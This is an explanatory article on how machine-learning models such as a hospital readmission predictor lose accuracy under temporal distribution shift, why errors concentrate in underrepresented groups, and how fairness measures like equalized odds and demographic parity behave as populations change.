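# Model robustness under distribution shift over time, and why performance can degrade for underrepresented groups

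## What changes over time and how group performance is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Temporal shift is distribution shift that happens over time. In medicine, for example, patients age, treatments improve and clerks adopt new codes, so the old records a model learned from represent new cases poorly. The model's accuracy can fall even though nobody has changed it. It may fall more for an underrepresented group, meaning one with few examples in the training data, the recorded outcomes or the evaluation data, than for the majority. This larger drop is easy to miss because a small group has little effect on an overall average.

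A hospital model that predicts readmission, for example, takes the information in a patient's record at discharge (age, diagnoses, blood tests, earlier stays) and estimates the probability of an unplanned return within 30 days. Nurses then phone the patients at highest risk. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a readmission model that runs inside the live record system of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. They attribute distribution shift in hospitals to changes in clinical practice, the patient population and information systems.

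### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for the inputs and y for the outcome, with y = 1 for a patient who returns and y = 0 for one who does not. The joint distribution P_t(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of record and outcome among patients discharged at time t. Temporal shift means that this distribution at the time of use differs from the one at the time of training. It factors in two ways:

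P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y | x) = P_t(y) · P_t(x | y)

The first product separates the mix of patients, P_t(x), from the readmission risk for a given record, P_t(y | x). The second separates the readmission rate, P_t(y), from the distribution of records among patients who are readmitted and among those who are not, P_t(x | y).

In covariate shift, P_t(x) changes and P_t(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a large nursing home opens near the hospital. An 85-year-old with heart failure is as likely to be readmitted as before, but the hospital now treats many more such patients. If the training data included few of them, the model may have learned their risk poorly, and that error now affects a larger share of its predictions.

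In label shift, P_t(y) changes and P_t(x | y) stays the same. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) applies the idea only to problems in which the outcome shapes the inputs, as a disease produces its symptoms. Suppose that most readmissions come from infections caught on the ward, which already show in temperature and blood counts at discharge, and that an outbreak raises the readmission rate from 10% to 20%. Readmitted patients show the same pattern of temperatures and blood counts as before, but there are more of them. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of readmission rise by a factor of 2.25 (the overall odds go from 1:9 to 1:4), so a record that used to indicate a 30% risk now indicates a 49% risk.

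Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. For example, if the hospital starts sending a nurse to the home of every heart-failure patient, the same patient record indicates a lower risk than it did before. A model trained before the programme overestimates that risk, and training it on more data from that period would not help. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three to handle.

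Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found papers that define covariate shift as requiring P(y | x) to stay constant, and one that defines it as requiring P(y | x) to change. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses "concept drift", the more common name for concept shift, to mean a change in P(y | x), while many other authors use it for any change in the joint distribution. Holzinger and Colletti add that the three kinds of shift rarely occur alone.

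The data may not show which kind of shift has occurred. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which disease severity is not recorded. Sicker patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover, so when severity changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, although the treatment works as before. The readmission model has the same weakness. If sicker patients begin to arrive and the record does not capture how sick they are, patients with identical records will have a higher risk of readmission than before. Statistically, this is concept shift, even though the cause is a change in which patients arrive.

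Shifts can also be sudden, gradual or recurrent. A sudden shift has an identifiable date. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* gives the example of new diagnosis codes introduced during the coronavirus pandemic, which hurt the performance of models trained on the older codes. The slow ageing of a town's population is a gradual shift. Seasonal change, such as the return of winter illness, is an example of what *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls recurrent drift, in which earlier conditions return after an interval. If a model's performance dips in January and also dipped the previous January, the model may not need repair. A model trained only on summer discharges will do badly in its first winter, even if nothing in the hospital has changed from one year to the next.

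### Random splits and time splits

Developers normally test a model on records they kept out of training. In a random split, they shuffle all the records, train on perhaps 80% and test on the rest. If the hospital's records run from 2018 to 2023 and a test patient was discharged in March 2021, the training data includes many other patients discharged that month. The score then reflects interpolation within conditions the model has already met, as *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of a ship's fuel use, puts it.

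*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a collection of datasets for studying temporal shift, describes the training distribution as a weighted mixture of the distributions at each time, P_train = Σ a_t P_t, and the test distribution as a mixture with its own weights, P_test = Σ b_t P_t. Random shuffling makes the two sets of weights equal, apart from chance, so the training and test distributions match no matter how much the patients of 2018 differ from those of 2023. Reshuffling with another random seed gives the same result.

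In a time split, developers pick a date, train on records up to that date and test on records after it. The later records give an out-of-distribution score. Records held back from the training period give an in-distribution score, because they share the training data's source and period. The difference between the two scores estimates how much performance is lost over time. Often this comparison is not possible because the datasets lack timestamps. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 datasets used to compare models on tabular data. They judged that 53 could contain drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to check.

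In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) advise against splitting data by time while a model is under development, because the newest patients, who most resemble those the model will be used on, are left out of the training data. They would rather develop the model on all the data and evaluate it later on new patients. Their objection is sound for a hospital that wants the best model right away, but it matters less when the purpose is to learn how fast a model's performance declines. A team can also do both by measuring the decline with a time split, then retraining on all the records before deployment.

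### Measures of performance

The model produces a probability, but the nurses need a list of names, so the hospital has to choose a threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the choice should follow from the consequences of each kind of mistake. A threshold of 20% means the hospital will accept up to four unneeded calls for each call to a patient who would have come back. The table shows invented results for 1,000 discharges, 900 from a majority group A and 100 from a minority group B.

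| | Readmitted, flagged | Readmitted, not flagged | Not readmitted, flagged | Not readmitted, not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 63 | 27 | 162 | 648 | 900 |
| Group B | 9 | 11 | 16 | 64 | 100 |
| All | 72 | 38 | 178 | 712 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight from the bottom row:

- Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate, is the share of readmitted patients whom the model flagged: 72 / 110 = 65%.
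- Specificity is the share of patients who stayed home and had no flag: 712 / 890 = 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the remainder of that group: 178 / 890 = 20%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that turn out to be correct: 72 / 250 = 29%.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated by grouping patients by their outcome, which nobody knows on the day of discharge. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, which is closer to what a nurse with a call list experiences.

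Two other measures use the predicted probabilities. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so dividing them all by 100 would not change it, even though they would become useless for setting a threshold. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, would show this problem. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients it gives a 20% risk should return.

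### Comparing groups

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in a stated performance measure. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, subtract the value for the advantaged group from the value for the disadvantaged one, so that zero is the ideal. The invented hospital gives these figures:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 45% | −25 points |
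| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Positive predictive value | 28% | 36% | +8 points |
| Share of patients flagged | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The model misses more than half of the group B patients who are readmitted, yet a patient it flags is more likely to be readmitted in group B than in group A. This is because readmission is more common in group B (20%) than in group A (10%). If group B had group A's readmission rate but kept its own error rates, its positive predictive value would be only 20%. A fairness gap is therefore meaningful only if the measure is specified.

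The model meets demographic parity exactly, since it gives positive predictions to both groups at equal rates. It fails equalized odds, which requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity for allowing this sort of case, where selection is careful in one group and careless in the other but the percentages match. This can easily happen when one group supplied little training data. They also pointed out that demographic parity can rule out a perfect model. A flawless predictor would flag 10% of group A and 20% of group B, and so violate it.

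*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the selection of a criterion "a policy choice". If the telephone call substantially helps patients, those the model misses are the ones wronged, so sensitivity matters most. If a flag imposes a burden, false positives matter more.

Calibration also needs to be broken down by group. Suppose the average predicted readmission risk is 11% in both groups. The model's overall total of 110 expected readmissions matches the 110 observed, but group A had 90 readmissions when 99 were expected, and group B had 20 when 11 were expected.

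Fairness drift is the widening or narrowing of a fairness gap over time. Davis, Walsh and Matheny defined it as "differential performance drift across subpopulations", meaning that a model's performance changes for one group and changes less, or in the opposite direction, for another.

### Three ways to be underrepresented

The training data may contain few examples from Group B. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe how data collection favours people who are easy to reach, such as students at the researcher's own university, and leaves out others, such as prisoners. A model trained on few examples from a group has little data for learning how records relate to risk in that group.

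A group can also have many records but few recorded outcomes. Davis, Walsh and Matheny caution that their hospital's data may undercount readmissions because some patients return to a different facility. If members of group B mostly live closer to another hospital and return there, the files will show no readmission. The model then learns to predict low risk for them, and those predictions look correct when tested against the same files. Lenders have a related problem because applicants they reject never acquire a repayment history.

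A shortage of evaluation cases doesn't change the model, but it makes estimates of its performance less precise. Group B's sensitivity of 45% is based on 20 readmitted patients, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 66%. Estimates for shorter periods are even less precise. If the 1,000 discharges cover a year, group B has about five readmissions per quarter, and one more or one fewer correctly flagged patient changes the quarterly sensitivity by about 20 percentage points. Even with national data on more than 1.7 million operations, Davis, Dorn and colleagues had too few cases to compare racial groups other than Black and White patients. A hospital that buys a model trained on ample data from elsewhere may have this shortage without the other two.

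### Overall performance and the gap

In practice, overall performance can hold steady or fall, and in either case a fairness gap can hold steady or change. The table starts from the hospital's first-year sensitivity and gives one possible second year for each of these four combinations.

| Second year | Group A | Group B | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 63 of 90 (70%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 65% | 25 points |
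| Overall stable, gap stable | 63 of 90 (70%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 65% | 25 points |
| Overall falling, gap stable | 54 of 90 (60%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 55% | 25 points |
| Overall stable, gap changing | 65 of 90 (72%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 65% | 37 points |
| Overall falling, gap changing | 54 of 90 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 57% | 15 points |

Overall performance can fall while the gap between groups remains stable, even if the model gets no worse for any group. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists sub-population shift, in which the groups' shares change while each group's own distribution stays the same. If group B grew from 10% to 30% of patients, overall sensitivity would drop from 65% to 58% even though sensitivity within each group had not changed.

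When the overall figure is stable but the gap changes, two extra patients found in group A offset two extra patients missed in group B, so a hospital that monitors only the total does not detect the change. In the last row, the gap narrows from 25 points to 15 because the model now misses nine more patients in group A, while group B is no better off than before.

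## Theoretical reasons why errors concentrate in underrepresented groups

A model's overall error is the average of its errors in each group, weighted by the group's share of cases. If π_g is the share of group g and R_g is the model's error in that group, then

R = Σ π_g R_g

Suppose group A makes up 92% of a hospital's patients and group B 8%, and a model is correct for 90% of group A and 88% of group B. Its overall accuracy is 0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 88% = 89.8%. Some years later it is correct for 90.7% of group A and 80% of group B. Overall accuracy is still 89.8%, although the error rate in group B has risen from 12% to 20%. A gain of 0.7 points in group A cancels a loss of 8 points in group B because group A has 11.5 times as many patients.

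The weighted average that can hide a loss in group B also partly explains why the loss falls on that group, because training uses the same average. Most models learn by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), a search for the parameters with the lowest average error on the training records. A small group contributes little to that average, so reducing its errors lowers the average only slightly.

### Pooled training

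The simplest possible model predicts one constant, c, for everybody. Let the average outcome be 0 in group A and 1 in group B, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and ignore the variation within each group. The average squared error is

0.9c² + 0.1(1 − c)²

which is lowest at c = 0.1. The squared error is then 0.01 in group A and 0.81 in group B. More records with the same mix of groups would give the same answer.

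If the group averages differ by d and group B's share is p, the best constant prediction lies pd from group A's average, and the squared errors are p²d² in group A and (1 − p)²d² in group B. Group B's small share therefore does harm only if the groups differ, since the model is equally good for both at any share when d = 0.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) showed that this disparity can grow when a company retrains a model on data from its own users, because badly served users leave. In one example, half the users have an outcome of −1 and half an outcome of 1, and a prediction of 0 serves both halves equally. If the share of users who stay falls exponentially with their squared error, this balance is unstable. A slight surplus on one side pulls the prediction that way, more users on the other side leave, and the next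 model's prediction moves further in the same direction. In a simulated classification task, two groups started with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, and after 500 rounds one of them supplied almost no data. The argument depends on users being free to leave, so it fits a speech recogniser better than a hospital's risk score.

A more flexible model can avoid the compromise if its inputs reveal which group a patient belongs to, because it can then predict 0 for group A and 1 for group B and make no errors. But *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) cautions that training may not find this solution, since group B has few records and ERM still prioritizes group A. It cites chest X-ray classifiers that were flexible enough to treat men and women differently and were given images that clearly revealed the patient's sex. These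 classifiers still did worse on whichever sex was in the minority than classifiers trained on that sex alone.

The law can also rule out this solution. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) note in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that people commonly read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding lenders to use different models for different groups.

### When the mix of groups changes

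Pooled training fits a model to the mix of groups in the training data, which may differ from the mix where the model is used. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives the example of a model trained at academic medical centres, where a minority makes up 10% of patients, and then used in a region where the same minority makes up 30%.

The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each training record by its group's share in use divided by its share in training. The weights here are 3 for group B and 0.78 for group A. They move the best constant from 0.1 to 0.3, so the squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.49 in group B and rises from 0.01 to 0.09 in group A.

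The drawback is that a few minority records now have a large influence on the model. Asiaee and Aryan's bound on the resulting sampling error is proportional to λ²/n_B + (1 − λ)²/n_A, where λ is the total weight on group B and n_A and n_B are the numbers of records. With 900 records from group A and 100 from group B, this comes to 0.0010 at λ = 0.1, 0.0014 at λ = 0.3 and 0.0028 at λ = 0.5. They therefore recommend a weight between the two shares:

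λ = (1 − γ) · (share in use) + γ · (share in training)

The number γ lies between 0 and 1. It should be larger when group B has few records or when the two groups need similar predictions.

In their simulation, the group's share was 10% in training and 50% in use. The best weight was about 30%, but the benefit was small. Log loss (lower is better) was 0.542 with this weight, 0.551 with no correction and 0.556 with full correction, and results varied by about 0.04 between runs. In a harsher test, they predicted income from 500 census records, only 1% of them from women, and tested on equal numbers of women and men. Accuracy was 81.3% with full correction, 82.1% with no correction and 82.3% with a compromise weight. The method also assumes that only the groups' shares change, so it cannot correct for concept shift (a change in the relation between inputs and outcome) within a group.

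### Bias, variance and noise

Even without any change in the mix, a small group gives a model less to learn from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate this problem from two others. Imagine training the same type of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. For squared error, the expected error in group g is

error_g = bias_g + variance_g + noise_g

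Bias is the squared difference between the models' average prediction and the best possible prediction from the inputs. Variance is the spread of the models' predictions around their average. Noise is the error that remains with the best possible prediction, because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. The fairness gap is the sum of the groups' differences in bias, variance and noise.

A group's size affects variance most directly. Suppose a hospital estimates each group's readmission rate from that group's own records, with 900 records for group A and 100 for group B. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the variance of the estimate is nine times as large for group B. A group's share of the data can also affect bias, as it did with the single constant. Petersen and colleagues point out that the share never affects noise.

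| Source of the gap | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | One model too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model, or separate models |
| Variance | Few records from one group and a very flexible model | More records from that group, or a simpler model |
| Noise | Inputs that predict the outcome less well in one group | New or better inputs |

The remedies can work against each other. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of two groups, error rates rose for both because each model had fewer records to train on.

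Chen and colleagues also measured how much more data would help. With census data on income, going from 1,000 to 10,000 training records cut the gap in false-negative rates between men and women by 40%. Extrapolating the curve, they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The gap was wider among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of the women with high incomes and 16% of the men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. They suggest that the recorded variables explain less about managers' pay for women than for men, which may account for part of the gap. If so, finer job categories might help more than extra records.

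When two groups share a model, sampling error in one group's data also affects the other group. Fallah and colleagues show that in linear models, this can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, and that the effect depends on both the number of records and how widely inputs vary within each group. When the groups need similar models, they recommend collecting more data from the group whose errors matter more and whose inputs vary more. When the groups need very different models and their input distributions are unknown, they recommend collecting similar amounts of data from each.

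### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) favours such a rule whenever it works for the majority, because the rule then lowers the average error even if it produces wrong predictions for everyone else. Some chest X-ray models use demographic features as shortcuts.

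Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test called Waterbirds, in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image model classified the training images of every group almost perfectly. On test images, its accuracy averaged 97.3% but was 60.0% in its worst group, so high training accuracy for a minority group does not guarantee high accuracy on new images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found that, with strong shortcuts, models often fitted the minority training examples perfectly but were almost always wrong for minority groups in the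 test data, while they were almost always right for majority groups.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that making a model larger can raise its error on minority groups even as its average error falls. Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise few examples, and a model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the examples where the shortcut fails. Discarding some majority examples kept minority error low, but giving minority examples more weight did not.

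Time adds a further risk, because the correlation behind a shortcut can weaken. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) derives the cost for a shortcut that no longer carries any information about the outcome. If h is the model's prediction and h̄ is the same prediction averaged over the shortcut feature, then

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The last term is the variation in predictions due to the shortcut. It is never negative, so relying on a shortcut that no longer has any predictive value can only add error. A shortcut that has weakened but is still predictive may still help on average.

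When a shortcut weakens, the gap between groups can widen or narrow, depending on which groups the change affects. Suppose a model predicts readmission by flagging patients who take a certain heart drug. Of the patients who are later readmitted, 90% in group A take the drug but only 50% in group B, where fewer people see a specialist. The model's sensitivity is therefore 90% for group A and 50% for group B. If doctors everywhere move half of the patients on this drug in each group to a newer one that the model does not flag, sensitivity drops to 45% and 25%, and the gap narrows from 40 points to 20. If only the clinics that serve group B make the switch, the gap widens to 65 points.

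### Change within one group

Concept shift can be faster in one group than in another. No general theorem implies that it will be faster in the smaller group, but a group's size does affect what happens after the shift.

Suppose groups A and B again make up 92% and 8% of patients, and patients with a certain record have a 20% risk of readmission in both groups. The hospital then starts a home-visit programme and retrains a model that cannot tell the groups apart. If the programme lowers the risk to 10% in group B only, the retrained model predicts 19.2%, almost twice group B's true risk. If the programme lowers the risk to 10% in group A only, the model predicts 10.8%, which is nearly right for group A but about half of group B's unchanged risk. Retraining can therefore harm a small group simply because the majority's circumstances have changed.

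A model that can tell the groups apart avoids this error but adapts slowly to group B. If the model needs 1,000 new records from a group to learn a new relation, a hospital that discharges 9,200 patients from group A and 800 from group B each year will collect enough records for group A in about six weeks and for group B in 15 months.

A hospital that monitors only overall performance may also miss the change if it is confined to one subgroup. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) gives an example that affects only women under 36 who work in the private sector. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) found in simulations that widely used drift detectors missed many such changes unless a large fraction of the data was affected.

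### Training for the worst-off group

Since the average is part of the problem, one proposed answer is to train on a different objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest error in whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max_g R_g(θ)

Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it increases the weights of groups with high error, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and adjusts the model most strongly on examples from heavily weighted groups. This takes about as long as ordinary training.

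In the example with a single constant, Group DRO would set the constant to 0.5. This lowers the squared error in group B from 0.81 to 0.25, but raises it in group A from 0.01 to 0.25 and raises the average from 0.09 to 0.25. In return, the hospital is protected against changes in the mix of groups, because the overall error can never exceed the error of the worst-off group.

Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ERM and with upweighting, which gives every group equal total weight in training. They used Waterbirds and two other datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences relate, and models can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. Each cell shows average accuracy, then accuracy in the worst group.

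| Test | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Upweighting did nearly as well on the image benchmarks but failed on MultiNLI.

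These gains depend on preventing the model from fitting its training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by ending training early. Otherwise, a large network can bring training error close to zero in every group, leaving almost no worst-group training error to reduce. With standard settings on CelebA, ERM and Group DRO both had 41.1% accuracy in the worst group.

Group DRO also requires a group label for every training example, so someone must decide in advance which groups matter. Hashimoto and colleagues' version works without labels by protecting every group above a chosen minimum size. Sagawa and colleagues warn that such broad protection can produce overly pessimistic models, optimized for implausible cases. Neither version protects against concept shift within a group after training.

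If a group's data is noisy, its error stays high whatever the model does, so Group DRO keeps giving it weight at the expense of groups that the model could serve better. More generally, a method can narrow a gap by making predictions worse for the better-off group, or for everyone, which critics call levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) cites a review of fairness methods in computer vision, which found that most of them narrowed the gap in true-positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group. In a medical test, a lower true-positive rate would mean more missed diagnoses.

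### How far underrepresentation is to blame

Petersen and colleagues object that underrepresentation does not have to cause poor performance, and that equal amounts of data do not ensure equal performance. Good evidence supports both points. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. The error was lowest for Hispanic patients, although they made up 3.4% of the total and White patients made up 70.8%. In a study of veterans, accuracy was also higher in the smaller group. Conversely, some chest X-ray classifiers trained only on women were still worse at finding certain diseases in women than in men. Petersen and colleagues suggest this is because breast tissue obscures part of the image, which would be a difference in noise.

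A theorem in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) is consistent with this. It shows that the accuracy gap between two groups is at most the sum of three quantities, none of which is group size: the noise in the groups, the distance between their distributions in the model's internal representation, and the difference between their best decision rules.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) held the amount of training data fixed and raised one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Accuracy did not change at all for some groups, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. Neither a group's earlier underrepresentation nor the model's poor initial performance on it reliably predicted the effect. The best predictor was the distance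 between the two groups in the model's internal representations. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by type of image raised accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race made little difference.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed the disadvantaged group from the training data. The gap in true-positive rates widened significantly in only two of eight settings. In the census income data, for example, the gap between men and women grew from 8 percentage points to 21. Mislabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners had the same effect as leaving out every woman, and mislabelling all of them widened the gap to 55 points.

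Telling groups apart lets a flexible model avoid a compromise between them, but it can also hurt a group whose labels are wrong. According to *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023), such a model can learn one group's missed diagnoses as if they were a feature of that group, which then bears the harm. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, the harm is spread across all of them.

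Even so, *Representation Matters* (2021) concludes that representation in training data is fundamental to models that work for a whole population, and Petersen et al. still recommend collecting diverse data. The formula for the single constant helps reconcile these positions, because group B's error, (1 − p)²d², depends on both its share and its difference from the majority. Alloula et al. and Ceccon et al. split their data at random, so they measured the effect of a small share with the difference between groups held fixed. That difference can grow over time. If group B stays at 10% of patients and d rises from 0.1 to 1, its squared error rises from 0.0081 to 0.81, even if the hospital retrains the model on current data.

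## How population change alters fairness measures in theory

Suppose a hospital checks its readmission model for fairness, then uses it without updating it as the patient population changes. Whether the model would still pass depends on which fairness measure the hospital chose and what changed in the population, because the same change can preserve one measure and worsen another.

### Label shift within groups

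Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a change in how common the outcome is within each group. For instance, readmission might become rarer in group B, while the kinds of records found among readmitted patients, and among those not readmitted, stay the same. P(y | group) changes, but P(x | y, group) does not. This is label shift whose size can differ between groups. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model that satisfies equalized odds before the shift still satisfies it afterward, but that the shift generally does not preserve demographic parity or equality of positive predictive value.

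The proof is short. An unchanged model with an unchanged threshold flags a fixed set of records in each group. Call this set F_g for group g. The two error rates are then

TPR_g = Σ P(x | y = 1, g), summed over the records x in F_g

FPR_g = Σ P(x | y = 0, g), summed over the same records

Neither sum includes the readmission rate, and this kind of shift leaves every term unchanged. Both rates therefore stay the same in each group, and if they were equal across groups, they remain equal.

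The selection rate, which is the share of patients flagged, and the positive predictive value (PPV) do depend on the readmission rate. If q_g is the readmission rate in group g,

selection rate = q_g · TPR_g + (1 − q_g) · FPR_g

PPV = q_g · TPR_g / selection rate

Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, and both start with a readmission rate of 10%. The rate then falls to 5% in group B. Per 1,000 patients in each group, the figures are:

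| | Group A, and group B before the change | Group B after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted | 100 | 50 |
| Readmitted and flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Not readmitted but flagged | 90 | 95 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 17% | 13.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 30% |

Equalized odds still holds exactly, but the groups now differ by 17 points in PPV and 3.5 points in selection rate. An auditor could therefore correctly report a new disparity or none, depending on whether they track PPV or equalized odds. Fairness measures have also diverged in long-term records of deployed prediction tools.

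The invariance itself is older than 2026. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, had already noted it, and medical statisticians teach a version of it for diagnostic tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, treats sensitivity and specificity as stable and predictive values as dependent on how common the disease is. Asiaee and Aryan add an account of the exceptions. If the model is better than chance in both groups, demographic parity survives only when

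(change in q_A) · (TPR_A − FPR_A) = (change in q_B) · (TPR_B − FPR_B)

In the example, readmission rates would have to change by the same number of percentage points in both groups. For PPV, the odds that a flag is correct equal the odds of readmission multiplied by TPR/FPR, so PPV stays equal across the groups only if their odds of readmission change by the same factor.

The hospital can also use the selection-rate formula to calculate a group's readmission rate from its selection rate, without waiting 30 days to see who returns. If group B's selection rate falls to 13.5%, its readmission rate must be (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 5%. Asiaee and Aryan use estimates of this kind to correct the predicted probabilities and then choose a threshold for each group that equalises selection rates. On simulated data, this cut the demographic parity gap from 10.6 points to 2.0. It also raised their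 equalized odds gap, the sum of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, from about 3 points to 15, and lowered accuracy from 82.7% to about 81%.

The invariance holds only if the model is unchanged, so even routine recalibration can break it. After group B's readmission rate falls, the model's predicted risks for that group are too high, and recalibration would multiply each patient's predicted odds by 9/19. If the hospital keeps a threshold of 20%, group B patients whose predicted risk was between 20% and about 34% are no longer flagged. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate both drop in group B, and equalized odds no longer holds.

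### When the cases themselves change

In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the equalized odds gap stayed near 3 points while the demographic parity gap ranged from almost zero to more than 20. Because they generated the data to satisfy their assumption, the simulations confirm the algebra but don't show how often real populations behave this way.

Changes in diagnostic practice are a common reason the assumption fails. Suppose a model with the same error rates predicts a disease that affects 100 of every 1,000 patients, and the clinics serving group B adopt a more sensitive test. The test finds 50 mild cases among patients whom doctors previously considered healthy. The model had already flagged 20 of these patients, who had counted as false positives. Group B now has 150 cases, and the model flags 100 of them, so its sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%. Its false-positive rate falls from 10%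 to 8%, and its PPV rises from 47% to 59%. The selection rate is still 17%, because neither the patients nor the model changed. Demographic parity still holds but equalized odds does not, the reverse of the earlier example. A hospital that inferred the disease rate from the selection rate would still get 10%, although doctors now diagnose 15%.

A change in prevalence can also change how severe the typical case is, even if the test stays the same. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a scenario in which people count as ill when a continuous trait, such as blood sugar, exceeds a cutoff. If the population's average falls, fewer people are above the cutoff, and those who are tend to be only slightly above it, which makes them harder to detect. Sensitivity falls and specificity rises, with differences of up to about 30% across the range of prevalence.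 By this reasoning, a disease that becomes rarer in group B may also become harder for the model to detect there.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out what has to stay constant for each measure to carry over:

| Measure | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Error rate among people with a given record | P(y given x) |
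| Demographic parity gap | P(x given group) |
| Equalized odds gap | P(x given y and group) |

The new test changes the first and third of these distributions but not the second. Real differences between populations can change all three. Schrouff and colleagues compared skin cases from a teledermatology service in the United States with cases from Colombia. The two groups differed in the patients' ages, in how often some conditions occurred at a given age and sex, and in the images of patients with the same condition, so none of the three guarantees applied.

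### Bounds on how far a gap can move

A hospital may not know how its population will change but may be willing to assume that the change will be limited. Chen, Raab and colleagues use such an assumption to calculate the largest gap that could result. For two groups under label shift, if the outcome rate in group g can change by at most B_g, then

new demographic parity gap ≤ old gap + Σ B_g · |TPR_g − FPR_g|

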